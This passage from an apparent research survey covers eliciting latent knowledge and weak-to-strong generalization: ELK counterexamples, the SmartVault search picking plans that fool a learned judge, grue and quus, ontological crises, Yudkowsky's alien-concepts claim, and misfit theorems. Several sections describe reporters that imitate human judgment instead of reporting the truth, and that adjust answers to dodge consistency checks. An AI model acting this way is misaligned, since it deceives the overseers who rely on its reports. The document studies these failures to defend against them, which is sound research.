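If mimicry does happen, it should become more likely as the capability gap between teacher and student widens. It could start earlier with an AI teacher, since a small model may take less computation to simulate than a person.

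### Penalties on computation and on late variables

Penalising computation time looks more promising. To answer even one question, the simulator has to carry out the inference a human would make from the whole video, whereas the translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed, and there is more to reuse as the predictor grows.

The counterexample is a training set in which the human's inference is easy. Simulating that inference then takes a small, fixed amount of computation, while a translator may have to look through many of the variables in a net that has, say, ten trillion of them. Developers would need questions that are hard to answer by simulating a person but easy for someone who knows what happened. Asking what an encrypted message in the video means wouldn't work, because neither reporter could answer. Christiano and colleagues say this counterexample leaves much more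 hope than the earlier ones, and they can't rule out that somebody will find suitable questions.

Developers could also penalise a reporter for relying on variables that the predictor computes late, or "downstream". The simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last, while the translator can use earlier results. Suppose a robber puts up a fake screen and takes the diamond, and the screen later rips. The translator can answer once the predictor has inferred the theft, but the simulator also needs the prediction of whether the rip will be visible.

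Changing the order of events defeats this penalty. Suppose a very competent robber first hacks the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the hack is complete, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but the robber may or may not take it. A reporter that stops as soon as it can predict what people will believe therefore finishes before one that waits to find out whether the diamond is stolen. The faster reporter answers "safe" even if the diamond is later stolen, which is the failure the penalty was supposed to prevent.

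Several contestants proposed limiting how many of the predictor's variables the reporter may use. The Alignment Research Center found that essentially the same counterexample applies if the reporter can choose its variables. Fixing the variables in advance avoids this, but then even an honest reporter may be unable to answer. For instance, a predictor might store facts as a list of statements, and the position of the fact the reporter needs could depend on what the predictor detected first.

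### Comparing answers across cases

A human simulator may also produce strange patterns over many cases, even if each answer looks reasonable. In one of the 2021 report's examples, the vault's actions have a feature that looks harmless, such as repeatedly accessing one part of a computer's memory, but helps corrupt the camera. When this feature is present, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to the diamond really being protected, so the diamond looks safe about half the time.

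People don't know what the feature does, so when they see a safe-looking diamond, they consider tampering and real protection equally likely. The simulator therefore reports each with a probability of about 25%. It almost never reports both together, because either one is enough to explain the video, whereas two unrelated events with those probabilities would coincide about 6% of the time. The translator reports 49% and 1%, with no sign that one event excludes the other. Developers could penalise reporters whose answers show this suspicious mutual exclusion, without knowing whether the diamond was safe in any single case.

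A contest entry by Sam Marks suggested that developers could penalise sudden jumps in a model's answers between nearly identical situations. For example, in a series of thefts, the screen might go up in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The translator's answers would hardly change from one theft to the next, but the simulator would switch from "gone" to "safe" once the screen went up too fast for the camera to record.

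Both checks have counterexamples. In reply to Marks's proposal, the Alignment Research Center described a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Adding "not" barely changes the predictor's state but greatly changes the world it describes, so the translator's answers would jump too. A reporter could hide the suspicious pattern by working out which correlations people will check and adjusting its answers to remove them. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some such strategy always exists, because consistency alone can't determine which of several consistent stories is true. They call this argument "very far from watertight", since adjusting the answers might take more computation than translating honestly.

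### How a search finds the plans that fool the judge

In the SmartVault, a search program chooses plans by how well they score, and this can turn a rare error into a common one. Suppose one plan in 1,000 fools the learned judge and gets the top score. If the search tries n plans at random, the chance that it meets at least one of these is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The chance that the search finds at least one plan that fools the judge is about 1% for 10 plans, 63% for 1,000, and 99.995% for 10,000. If no honest plan scores as high, the search carries out a plan that fools the judge whenever it finds one. The search over 10,000 plans therefore almost always selects one that the judge is wrong about, even though the judge is right about 99.9% of all plans.

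The result changes if plans that really protect the diamond can also earn the top score. If nine plans in 1,000 do, a random choice among the top plans is deceptive only 10% of the time. The danger is therefore greatest where fooling the camera is easier than stopping the thief, which is likely when the thieves are skilled.

The search keeps whichever plans score best, and a judge that relies on a human simulator gives high scores to plans whose tampering people can't detect. This can happen even if neither the predictor nor the search program aims to deceive people. With a direct translator, such a plan would score badly because the reporter would answer that the diamond is gone.

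Testing a random sample of plans would be a poor safeguard. A developer who checked 100, knowing exactly what each would do, would still miss the flaw about 90% of the time. Checking the plans that the search selects would be better, but people are least able to follow those. Christiano and colleagues note that developers could also use such scores as a reward in training. The model would then learn to produce high-scoring plans, with much the same risk.

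### How likely the worst case is

The counterexamples in the 2021 report show only that no remedy is guaranteed to work, because a breaker wins by describing a single possible situation, however improbable. The report does not predict that reporters will become human simulators. It calls even the starting proposal, with no remedies added, "prima facie plausible", because the predictor has to understand the situation anyway, and putting that understanding into human language may be the most natural way to answer. The report studies the worst case out of concern that methods that work on today's models could fail soon after AI systems surpass people, leaving little time to find new ones. At the time, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

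A real pretrained model might also find translation easier because it has learned from human text, so it may already represent many things in terms close to ours. The OpenAI team's results with linear probes suggest that a short translation exists for at least some concepts. The Game of Life example is the opposite extreme, since the predictor represents the game as cells while people think about it in terms of objects.

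However, pretraining on human text also makes simulation easier. Christiano and colleagues point out that the predictor already needs a good model of human behaviour, which the reporter could reuse instead of learning its own. They leave this out of their main argument because training can favour the simulator even without such reuse. But Burns and colleagues recognised that it is a serious concern for language models. Pretraining makes both simulation and the alternative easier, and we can't tell from the 2021 argument which it helps more.

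Another reply relies on the order of training. When the predictor is simple enough, translation may be the easiest way to answer, so developers could train an honest reporter then and improve both models in small steps. Each step would require only a small change to the translator, while switching to simulation would require a large one. According to the Alignment Research Center, many machine learning researchers similarly think that a model that learns honesty early will tend to stay honest.

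In the organisation's counterexample, a predictor acquires a completely new way of modelling the world. In the Game of Life, for example, it might switch from tracking moving objects to tracking individual cells. The old translation doesn't cover the new method, and simulating a human for those cases could be easier than learning a second translation. The reporter would then answer honestly about whatever the predictor represents in the old way and simulate a human for the rest, so tests on familiar facts would not reveal the problem.

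If developers had to use such a system now, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and reject a plan if even one reported tampering. They reason that a reporter that does well in training but fails later has most likely become a simulator, and a simulator would rarely report tampering when a human wouldn't. The method fails if training rewards any reporter for reporting tampering or for disagreeing with the others.

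Experiments are needed to find out whether actual models behave like translators or simulators. *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* calls for training models to answer honestly where people can check, then measuring whether they remain honest where people can't. No reliable method of making a model honest had appeared by November 2025, when *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) still described a "truth serum for AIs" as hypothetical. The paper tested techniques on a range of models that state things they believe to be false. The best techniques used prompts that encourage honesty and fine-tuning on general anti-deception data. Such tests require researchers to know when a model's statement is a lie, and in the diamond example people would not know.

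## Third view: the concept may have no settled counterpart

The elicitation view assumes that the strong student already has the intended concept, and the diamond example assumes that "Is the diamond still there?" has a definite answer. On a third view, one or both assumptions may be wrong. The student may divide up the world so differently that it has no counterpart to the teacher's concept. Or the teacher's past decisions may leave open how the concept applies to a new case.

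Suppose the vault holds a lump of jade and the year is 1763. People used the word "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which chemists first told apart a century later. The predictor can already tell them apart, and it predicts that a proposed plan would turn the owner's jadeite into nephrite. By every decision anyone had made about jade, the jade would still be in the vault. But the owner might have cared a lot about the change if he had known of it. Even with no mistakes in the labels, an honest reporter would have to choose between two readings of the word.

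### Grue and quus

Nelson Goodman discussed this problem in his 1955 book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, where he invented the word "grue". *Goodman's new riddle of induction* defines an object as grue if it is green and someone has observed it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has. Suppose people have examined 1,000 emeralds and all were green. Then all 1,000 were also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both fit this evidence, but the first predicts that the next emerald will be green and the second predicts that it will be blue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), learning from examples therefore requires distinguishing predicates that we may project onto new cases from predicates that we may not.

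The same holds for a teacher's labels. If the teacher has labelled 1,000 of a million possible programs as safe or unsafe, 2⁹⁹⁹⁰⁰⁰ different rules agree with every label.

Whether green is a simpler concept than grue depends on the concepts a person starts with. Let "bleen" be the reverse of grue. An object is bleen if it is blue and someone has observed it before now, or if it is green and nobody has. A person who grew up with grue and bleen would define green as "grue if observed before now, otherwise bleen", and would find green contrived. So a student's preference for simple rules helps only if the student finds the same things simple as we do.

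Goodman answered that "green" is better entrenched, because people have used it in far more past predictions. Some philosophers think this is not enough to justify the choice, but it plausibly describes how a language model behaves. A model trained on many sentences about green things, and almost none about grue ones, will probably continue with "green". It has much less precedent to draw on when it must classify a program that no person could have written as "safe" or unsafe.

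Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) makes the problem harder. Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. "Quus" is an operation that gives the same result as "plus" when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise, so all of this person's past sums fit both operations. Asked for 68 + 57, the person says 125, but what in the past shows that they meant plus by "+" and not quus? We can check a prediction about the next emerald by looking at its colour, but no later observation shows what somebody meant earlier.

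Even if the person was always disposed to say 125, that does not settle what they meant by "+", because people are also disposed to make mistakes in long sums, and those mistakes do not change what they mean. A developer who runs the weak teacher on a new case has the same problem, because the answer shows only the teacher's rule.

People do learn from examples, although these puzzles, taken alone, would rule out learning of any kind. The puzzles show how much learning depends on the learner's inductive bias. Two people apply "green" to new things in the same way because they have similar eyes, brains and upbringings. Whether a strong model has enough in common with its teacher to generalize as the teacher would is an empirical question.

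### Ontological crises

A goal can also lose its definition when an agent learns more about the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this problem an *ontological crisis*. An ontology is the set of concepts a system uses to represent the world. Suppose programmers give an agent a model of classical physics and the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which they define by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a better model based on quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Its goal no longer refers to anything in its model.

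Programmers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, such as the number on a reward channel, because the inputs stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people care about the temperature of the room, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate.

His alternative is to translate the goal. Let O₀ be the old model, O₁ the new one, and U the utility function, which gives each state of the old model a score. If φ is a function that takes each state of O₁ to a state of O₀, or to a probability distribution over such states, then

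new utility = U(φ(state in O₁))

where a distribution gets the average score of its states. The agent has to find φ from the structure of the two models, whatever names their states have. de Blanc looks for the φ, and a second function leading back, that make each model as good as possible at simulating the other. The agent takes a state in the new model, translates it into the old one, predicts the effect of an action there, translates the result back, and compares it with the new model's own prediction. It does the same in the other direction and also checks that the two models predict the same sensory input. A search program adjusts the two functions to reduce the total mismatch.

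He tried this on a corridor. The agent's model of the corridor has four cells, its sensors show only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. The model is then corrected to five cells. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the middle cell almost evenly between the old second and third cells. The translated goal gave a score of 1 to the right end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect.

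The same mapping also gives an example of an unsettled case if we apply it to a goal de Blanc did not consider, "be in the left half of the corridor".

| Cell in the five-cell corridor | Counterpart in the four-cell corridor | Score for "at the right end" | Score for "in the left half" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about 50% each | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
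| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

In the four-cell corridor, every cell was in either the left half or the right half. The middle cell of the five-cell corridor is in neither, and because the corridor is symmetrical, its structure gives no reason to choose one answer over the other. A student could call the middle cell "left" or "right" without contradicting any of the teacher's decisions.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is not computationally tractable for large ontologies. It also requires both models to be written out in full, which nobody can do for the ontology of a neural network, whether teacher or student. Still, the example shows that an ontological crisis need not be a disaster. Two goals that worked equally well in the old model can fare differently in the new one.

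### Model splintering

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, studied a more general version of the problem, which he called *model splintering*. This happens when someone moves from one imperfect model of the world to another, and an idea that worked well in the first splits into several or becomes undefined in the second. Armstrong's *“Generalised” models* gives the successive theories of gases as one example. The ideal gas law treats all gases alike, so "a litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure" describes one situation. Van der Waals's equation has different constants for different gases, so that situation becomes a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and so on. Anyone using a rule about "a litre of gas" now has to specify which of these it covers.

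Armstrong's moral example is honour. People once treated honour as vital, but the idea has since split into several more specific ones, such as honesty, reputation and courage. An instruction to "act honourably" is unclear when these conflict. Armstrong also mentions a case from a thought experiment in which a factory sorts blue, furred, glowing eggs containing vanadium from red, smooth, dark cubes containing palladium. The sorting rule worked because the features always came together. A red, dark, furred egg containing vanadium has some features of each kind, so its proper bin depends on why the factory was sorting. If the purpose was to collect vanadium, it belongs with the blue eggs.

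Splintering differs from the student-side shift in the Waterbirds example. A classifier may mislabel a waterbird on land, but everyone agrees on what the bird is, and more labelled examples of waterbirds on land could correct the error. With honour, the people who gave the instruction may not know the answer either. Armstrong therefore separates preferences that people have but did not fully express from preferences that are themselves underdefined. More feedback can supply the missing detail in the first case, but in the second, any answer people give when asked again is partly a new decision.

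Until somebody makes that decision, there is no right answer to score a student against. A cautious student could detect such cases and ask. For the jade, it could test whether its answer changes under several ways people might later refine the word, and warn the owner if it does. But a much stronger student might find that a large share of its cases deserve a warning, and the owner would then have to judge questions he lacks the concepts to understand.

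Armstrong's approach requires only a reasonable step from the current model to the next one, since people extend their moral ideas in the same way. It doesn't require a complete theory of what people value. If the factory's staff remove most odd objects before they reach the robot, the robot needs a rule only for the few that remain.

### Yudkowsky's graded claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the best-known advocate of the idea that advanced AI will lack our concepts. In item 33 of *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of dangers, he describes AI as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He writes that nobody knows what GPT-3 is thinking, and that its thoughts very likely would not translate well into human ones even if people could read them. His only argument for this in the item is that the network is opaque.

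He stated his view more carefully in a 2024 reply to Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024). He expects some noticeable overlap with our concepts among those that serve purely to predict the natural world, and would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects less overlap for concepts about actions and what one can do with things, and the least for *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on facts about the thinker. "Easy to understand" is reflective because nothing in the environment is easy in itself, and an AI that never experiences effort might have no such notion. It might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them. He allows that a mapping to the human concept could exist even in this case.

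Yudkowsky counts both human values and corrigibility (a system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down) as heavily reflective. MIRI's May 2025 edition of the list still contains item 33 unchanged, but the 2024 statement is easier to defend and more useful, because it predicts where overlap should fail first.

It also suggests that the problem could affect only part of what a label covers. The label "this code is safe" covers whether a program will crash, which is a matter of prediction; whether an attacker could use it to steal data, which depends on what attackers can do; and whether its users would mind what it does with their data, which depends on the users' values. If Yudkowsky is right, a student could keep the label's meaning for crashes but drift from it on privacy, and a test set made up mostly of crashes would not reveal the drift.

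The boundary between reflective and other concepts is disputed. In the discussion of Wentworth's post, one participant gives "marriage" as an example of a concept that is not reflective, and another objects that people disagree about who is married because they give different weight to religion, law and custom. Someone also asks whether two people would have the same trouble with each other, since no two brains are alike. If so, the difference is one of degree, and it is unclear how large a difference is too large. The gap should be smaller between a weak and a strong model from the same family that learned from similar text. But the weak model usually stands in for people, and two models could agree about what "safe" means while both differ from us.

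Wentworth reads Yudkowsky's item 33 as rejecting the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that many different learners arrive at the same concepts. If Yudkowsky were right, then in an extreme case a faithful translation of a human concept would be too long to fit in the AI. The AI could not be trained to follow instructions as people mean them, because it could not represent what they mean, and an AI that cared about preserving "humans" might preserve something that we would not call human. In a milder case, which Wentworth takes more seriously, the translation fits but is long, so developers would need great precision to instil it. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky's position a weight of roughly 10 to 20% and expects most human concepts to translate.

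### A separate worry about aiming

Yudkowsky also doubts that machine learning can reliably point a model at any target its builders choose, and this worry would remain even if a short translation existed. In *AGI Ruin*, he argues that training on an exact loss function need not produce a system that pursues what the loss measures once circumstances change. His evidence is that natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, yet people do not pursue that goal and invented contraception. He also writes that there is no known way to make training point a system at things in the world, such as a diamond, rather than at functions of its inputs and rewards.

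The two worries call for different remedies. If the student lacks the concept, developers have to teach it or find a near equivalent. If the student has it but training attaches the labels to something else, developers need a better training method. The evolutionary example doesn't clearly distinguish the two worries, because our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness for selection to target. A language model has at least been trained on a great deal of text about safety, so the example is weaker evidence about a model that already has the concept.

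Yudkowsky guessed in 2024 that more of his disagreement with others lies in this second worry. Wentworth replied that little of his own disagreement with Yudkowsky lies there, because he doesn't expect ordinary training to aim a model reliably either. He hopes for other methods, such as finding the part of a model that searches for plans and giving it a new target. Someone can therefore believe that strong models share our concepts and still expect training on a weak teacher's labels to fail.

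### An AI that models the world as quantum fields

In the discussion under his post, Wentworth describes an AI that models the entire world directly as quantum fields. People exist in this model as patterns in the fields, so the AI can predict what they will do and say. But no step of its reasoning uses the concepts "person", "company" or "accept". To instruct it, someone would have to specify what they want in terms of fields.

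Wentworth says he is playing devil's advocate. No real system could do the computation, and he does not expect a strong AI to work this way. The example shows how a system could be highly capable, and even deal successfully with people, without using their concepts.

Developers might train this AI to write programs that a human reviewer would accept. They cannot find the reviewer in its model of the world, so they reward it when it correctly predicts her verdict. While she is present, "a human would accept this" has a definite meaning because it is tied to a particular physical event, such as her pressing a button marked "accept". The developers can use that event to correct the AI whenever it is wrong, even though the AI represents her finger as a disturbance in a field.

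Once the reviewer leaves, the AI has to decide about programs she will never see, so there is no longer a button press to predict. The phrase now refers to whatever the AI's internal stand-in for her verdict computes, and many stand-ins would have matched her in training. One might compute what she would say after ten minutes with the program, which is mimicry. Another might compute what she would say after a year of study with every consequence explained to her, which may be closer to what the developers intended. A third might track the electrical signal from the button, whatever causes it. As in the quus problem, these rules agree on the earlier cases and can differ on later ones, with the reviewer's departure in place of the number 57.

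One participant in the discussion thinks the AI could solve this itself. It can predict how people would answer the question "Does this count as accepting?", so the developers could tell it to use the words as people understand them. But the AI has to interpret that instruction too, and the same choice of stand-ins arises for "as people understand them". Another reply is that an AI trained on books would constantly have to extract people's words from its simulation of them, so it would be well practised at finding out what a wise philosopher would say. This makes the right stand-in available, but the developers would still have to get the AI to use it, and to specify which philosopher, under what conditions, and what counts as having been persuaded fairly.

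Experiments seem able to reproduce the human's absence in some cases, although a defender of the thought experiment says they never can. Researchers can collect a reviewer's verdicts on new programs, withhold them from the model, and compare them with the model's verdicts afterwards. This test covers only programs she can judge. For programs beyond her understanding, only some of the stand-ins provide a verdict of hers for comparison, and researchers would have to decide which conditions of study and explanation should count.

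### Making the teacher's answers come out true

The direct translator in the diamond example is supposed to report what the predictor believes. A further objection is that even a reporter that never misstates those beliefs may fail, because a student can always find an interpretation that makes the teacher's answers true. *ELK Thought Dump* likewise treats the problem of meaning as central to eliciting latent knowledge.

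The reporter is like a dictionary that links human words to states of the predictor. Training rewards any dictionary that makes the teacher's answers true. It never supplies a correct pairing of a word with a state, and the predictor cannot correct a wrong one. The intended dictionary links "diamond" to the predictor's representation of diamonds. A scrambled one might link it to the representation of eggs, if every statement about diamonds in the training set were true of eggs. If the teacher makes a mistake, a scrambled dictionary can fit the training answers better than the intended one. In standard formal logic, any consistent set of sentences is true under some interpretation, and a large network has many states from which to build one.

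A rough count shows when this is a serious threat. There are 2ᵇ possible dictionaries with a length of b bits. If each had an independent 50% chance of making any one yes-or-no answer come out true, then about

2ᵇ × 2⁻ⁿ = 2ᵇ⁻ⁿ

of them would fit n answers by luck. With 1,000 answers and dictionaries of 100 bits, the expected number is 2⁻⁹⁰⁰, so a short dictionary that fits is almost certainly no accident. If the right dictionary takes a million bits, about 2⁹⁹⁹⁰⁰⁰ wrong ones of the same length fit as well. Real dictionaries do not behave like independent coin tosses, but the comparison explains why the length of the translation matters so much. A preference for simple dictionaries defeats accidental scrambles when human concepts translate briefly, and gives much less protection when they do not.

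A reporter could also construct a bad dictionary to match the teacher's answers. It would first work out what the teacher would say, then find an interpretation of the predictor's state that makes this true. It would technically be reporting the predictor's beliefs, but it would give the same answers as a human simulator, so adding more labels from the same teacher cannot expose it.

The objection is strongest against methods that treat the predictor as a black box. How the predictor uses a state limits what the state can sensibly mean. If developers alter the state labeled "diamond" in the dictionary and the predicted videos of diamonds stay the same, the dictionary is wrong. One proposal is therefore to train the reporter on the work of experts who study the insides of networks, and to follow each of the predictor's concepts from the moment it forms in training. But the reporter would also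 learn the experts' systematic errors, and the experts would need far better methods than they had when the proposal was made. And in the jade case, evidence from inside the network could show exactly how the predictor distinguishes the two minerals, but not which one the owner's word covers.

### Two replies, and what they establish

The first reply is that a system can hardly predict people well without their concepts. A participant in the discussion under Wentworth's post argues that an efficient model of people will contain their values as fairly explicit variables, because predicting people by treating them as agents with goals takes little computation. The same may be true of values that people fail to live up to. A model that has to predict how people talk about their ideals benefits from knowing what they are trying to describe, just as someone predicting students' errors in a mathematics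 problem benefits from knowing the right answer.

This is a good reason to doubt that a model trained on human text lacks our concepts altogether, but less reason to expect it to have a single, precise version of them. *The AI is the model* points out that "Charlie wants to go to the gym" is true only in a description abstract enough to contain Charlie, wanting and gyms, not as a fact about atoms. No level of abstraction is the one true level. A model may therefore contain several descriptions of what a person wants, which agree on everyday cases and differ on strange ones.

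The reply also doesn't show that the concept guides what the model does. The participant who makes it says so directly, and sees no reason to expect the AI's own values to be related to these representations in a way we would like. The OpenAI probes showed a mild gap between what a model represents and what it does, since they recovered more right answers from the students' activations than the students themselves gave. A model may also need a concept of human approval just to obtain approval, for instance by predicting which answer an examiner will mark as correct.

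The second reply is that an AI with wholly foreign concepts could not understand our books or equations, so it would have to rediscover physics by experiment, which takes time and equipment however fast it thinks. It would also be poor at manipulating people. On this argument, an AI that is dangerous soon must share a good part of our ontology.

This reply holds up well against the extreme form of item 33. The devil's advocate can answer that the quantum-field AI would predict everything without reading our books, but that would take impossible amounts of computation. The reply is much weaker against the graded claim, because the concepts needed for using our physics are mostly the predictive ones that Yudkowsky already expects an AI to share. Like the first reply, it also concerns what a system can understand, rather than what it bases its decisions on. For example, a historian can learn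 what a medieval court meant by honour well enough to predict its verdicts in cases it never heard, without ever basing a decision on that concept.

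## Does a stronger student copy its teacher's errors?

A strong student should avoid many of its teacher's errors if the elicitation view is right, and learn to reproduce them if the argument about human simulators is right. Students in the OpenAI experiments avoided some errors and copied others. Since 2024, theorists have tried to prove, in simplified models, when a student must outperform its teacher. In nearly all of these proofs, the student does better because something prevents it from copying its teacher perfectly. The obstacle differs from proof to proof, and some of these obstacles would disappear as students become stronger.

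### The misfit theorem

Several later papers build on a theorem by Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. It concerns tasks with numerical answers, such as rating how risky a program is. For two rules f and g, let

d(f, g) = average of (f(x) − g(x))² over the cases x

Write T for the teacher's rule, S for the student's and C for the correct one. The theorem is

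d(S, C) ≤ d(T, C) − d(S, T)

The last term is the *misfit*, how much the student's outputs still differ from its teacher's after training. So if the teacher's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15.

The theorem has three conditions. First, the correct rule must be among the rules the student can learn. Second, those rules must form a convex set, which means any weighted average of two of them also belongs to the set. This is true, for example, when developers leave a pretrained network unchanged and train only a final linear layer on top of it. Third, training must find the rule in the set that is closest to the teacher's. The teacher's errors can be of any kind.

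In the geometric proof, each possible rule is a point, and d is the squared distance between two points. The student's rules form a convex region, meaning one without dents. The correct rule lies inside this region, and the teacher's rule usually lies outside. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest the teacher's rule. Two lines run from that point, one to the teacher's rule and one to the correct rule.

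The angle between these lines must be at least 90 degrees, because the student is already at the point in the region nearest the teacher. If the angle were smaller, moving the student slightly towards the correct rule would bring it closer to the teacher, and it would still be inside the region because the region has no dents. In a triangle with an angle of at least 90 degrees, the square of the side opposite that angle is at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides. Here that side joins the teacher to the correct rule, so d(T, C) ≥ d(S, T) + d(S, C), which rearranges to the theorem.

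For a student that trains only a linear layer, the angle is exactly 90 degrees, and the gain equals the misfit. In simulations with such students, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain and the misfit were almost equal.

### When knowing more means copying more

To illustrate the theorem, suppose the correct risk score is c = 0.9a + 0.3b, where a and b are unrelated features of a program, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The teacher has access only to a, so its best rule is 0.9a, with a mean squared error of 0.3² = 0.09. Three students, each with a linear layer, learn from an unlimited number of this teacher's labels.

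| Features the student can use | Rule it learns | Misfit | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| c only | 0.9c | 0.081 | 0.009 |
| a and b separately | 0.9a | 0 | 0.09 |
| c and a | 0.9a | 0 | 0.09 |

The student that has only the finished concept c removes 90% of the teacher's error without seeing any correct labels. The other two students can represent everything this one can and more, including the teacher's rule, so they fit the teacher's labels perfectly and remove none of its error. When the misfit is zero, the theorem no longer guarantees that the student's error is smaller than the teacher's.

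To avoid copying the teacher's errors in this setting, the student must have the intended concept and either lack the teacher's rule or have some reason not to use it.

The same limit applies to classification, where a model predicts probabilities, and to students whose possible rules do not form a convex set. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that a student's error can be lower than its teacher's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. They point out the paradox that training minimises the disagreement a student needs to improve on its teacher. They also prove that a student that closely imitates its teacher ends up about as badly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence is off by a similar amount.

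### Where the guarantee stops

The misfit theorem compares errors averaged over one mix of cases. Suppose programs of kinds A and B are equally common in training and the correct score for both is 0. The teacher gives A a score of 0.6 and B a score of 0. The student can't tell the two kinds apart, so it gives both 0.3, the single score that best fits the teacher's. The teacher's mean squared error is 0.18 and the student's is 0.09, as the theorem allows. But if all the new programs are of kind B, the teacher is right and the student is off by 0.3 every time. The student improved on average by spreading part of the error to cases that the teacher had right. So even when all its conditions hold, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the student will be more accurate than the teacher under student-side shift.

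Charikar and colleagues note that their theorem does not cover classification. If the inequality held for the error rates of yes-or-no answers, a student could never be wrong where its teacher was right, because each such case would add to both the student's error and its disagreement with the teacher, and nothing could offset it. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to models that predict probabilities, with misfit defined as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

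On real data, the student's error can be higher than the teacher's error minus the misfit, which breaks the simple inequality. In one test, a pretrained chemistry model learned to predict a property of molecules from eight weaker models in turn. Its error exceeded this limit all eight times, for instance 1.07 instead of 0.90. A second theorem by Charikar and colleagues allows for this by adding terms for students that can only approximate the correct rule and have a limited number of labels. One of these terms shrinks with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels.

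Misfit can also mean that the student got worse. When Charikar and colleagues let the better model teach the worse one, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy. The same happened when they kept the larger model as the student but pretrained both models on little data, because the larger one then learned the poorer features. "Strong" in these theorems refers to the quality of a model's features, not its size. A developer who measures only the disagreement between student and teacher can't tell whether the student gained or lost accuracy.

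### Similar cases that need the same answer

A student may be unable to fit its teacher's mistakes because it treats similar cases alike. Suppose the teacher mislabels one program but labels nine close variants of it correctly. A student that gives all ten programs the same answer fits the labels best by answering correctly, which matches nine labels instead of one.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turn this idea into a bound. For a student that always gives neighbouring cases the same answer,

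student's error ≤ disagreement with the teacher + α(1 − 1.5c)

where α is the teacher's error rate and c measures how closely the correctly labelled cases are connected to the mislabelled ones. If c is 0, the bound is just the disagreement plus the teacher's error, which is true of any student. If c is above two thirds, the last term is negative, and the bound can fall below the teacher's own error.

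One experiment used a crude teacher that labels film reviews. It calls a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can copy this teacher perfectly by ignoring every other word. The student in the experiment was instead a linear layer trained on features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents the meaning of a text, and it could not fit the labels exactly.

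| Reviews | Measured c | Teacher's error | Student's error (worst of five runs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative, labelled by the teacher | 0.85 | 11% | 4% |
| Positive, labelled by the teacher | 0.50 | 33% | 35% |
| Negative, no label | – | – | 16% |
| Positive, no label | – | – | 29% |

The same student corrected most of its teacher's errors on negative reviews and none, on balance, on positive ones, where the connections were weaker.

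The two bottom rows give evidence about student-side shift, because the student judged reviews of a kind the teacher never labelled, and it did much better than chance. Lang and colleagues also have a theorem for this situation, but it applies only if the unlabelled cases have enough neighbours among the labelled ones. A program unlike anything the teacher labelled has no such neighbours, so the theorem does not cover it.

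*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) attributes the student's improvement over its teacher to "overlap" cases, which contain both an easy pattern that the teacher can use and a hard one that only the student can use. For example, a program might call a function from a list of dangerous ones and also contain a subtle flaw. The teacher labels the program correctly because of the function. The student can learn from that label that the flaw is dangerous too, and then recognise the flaw in programs that call none of the listed functions.

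This mechanism works only against isolated mistakes. If the teacher misjudges a whole family of similar programs, the labels on neighbouring programs are wrong too, so they don't contradict the mistake. The effect of a stronger student is harder to predict. It may group programs by what they do rather than how they look, which would help. But it may also distinguish cases that a weaker student would have to treat alike, and so fit more of the teacher's mistakes.

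### What pretraining contributes

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a student that starts without useful concepts in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. In their model, the correct answer depends on a single direction in a space of many dimensions, and the student learns by turning its own direction towards it. With 10,000 dimensions, a random starting direction typically has a correlation of about 0.01 with the correct one. On tasks that are hard in a certain mathematical sense, a student that starts there makes essentially no progress if the number of labels grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, even when the labels are correct.

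Pretraining can bring the student close enough to the correct direction for training on the teacher's labels to bring it closer still. Yao, Wang and colleagues model pretraining as finding the direction in which the data vary most. Their proof guarantees success only when the student starts within about 0.6 to 6 degrees of the correct direction, depending on the type of network, but in simulations students succeeded from as far as 50 degrees away. The teacher still limits the result. The bound on the student's error levels off at a value that grows with the square of the teacher's systematic bias. In long simulated runs, well-prepared students quickly outperformed their teacher, then slowly declined towards its level.

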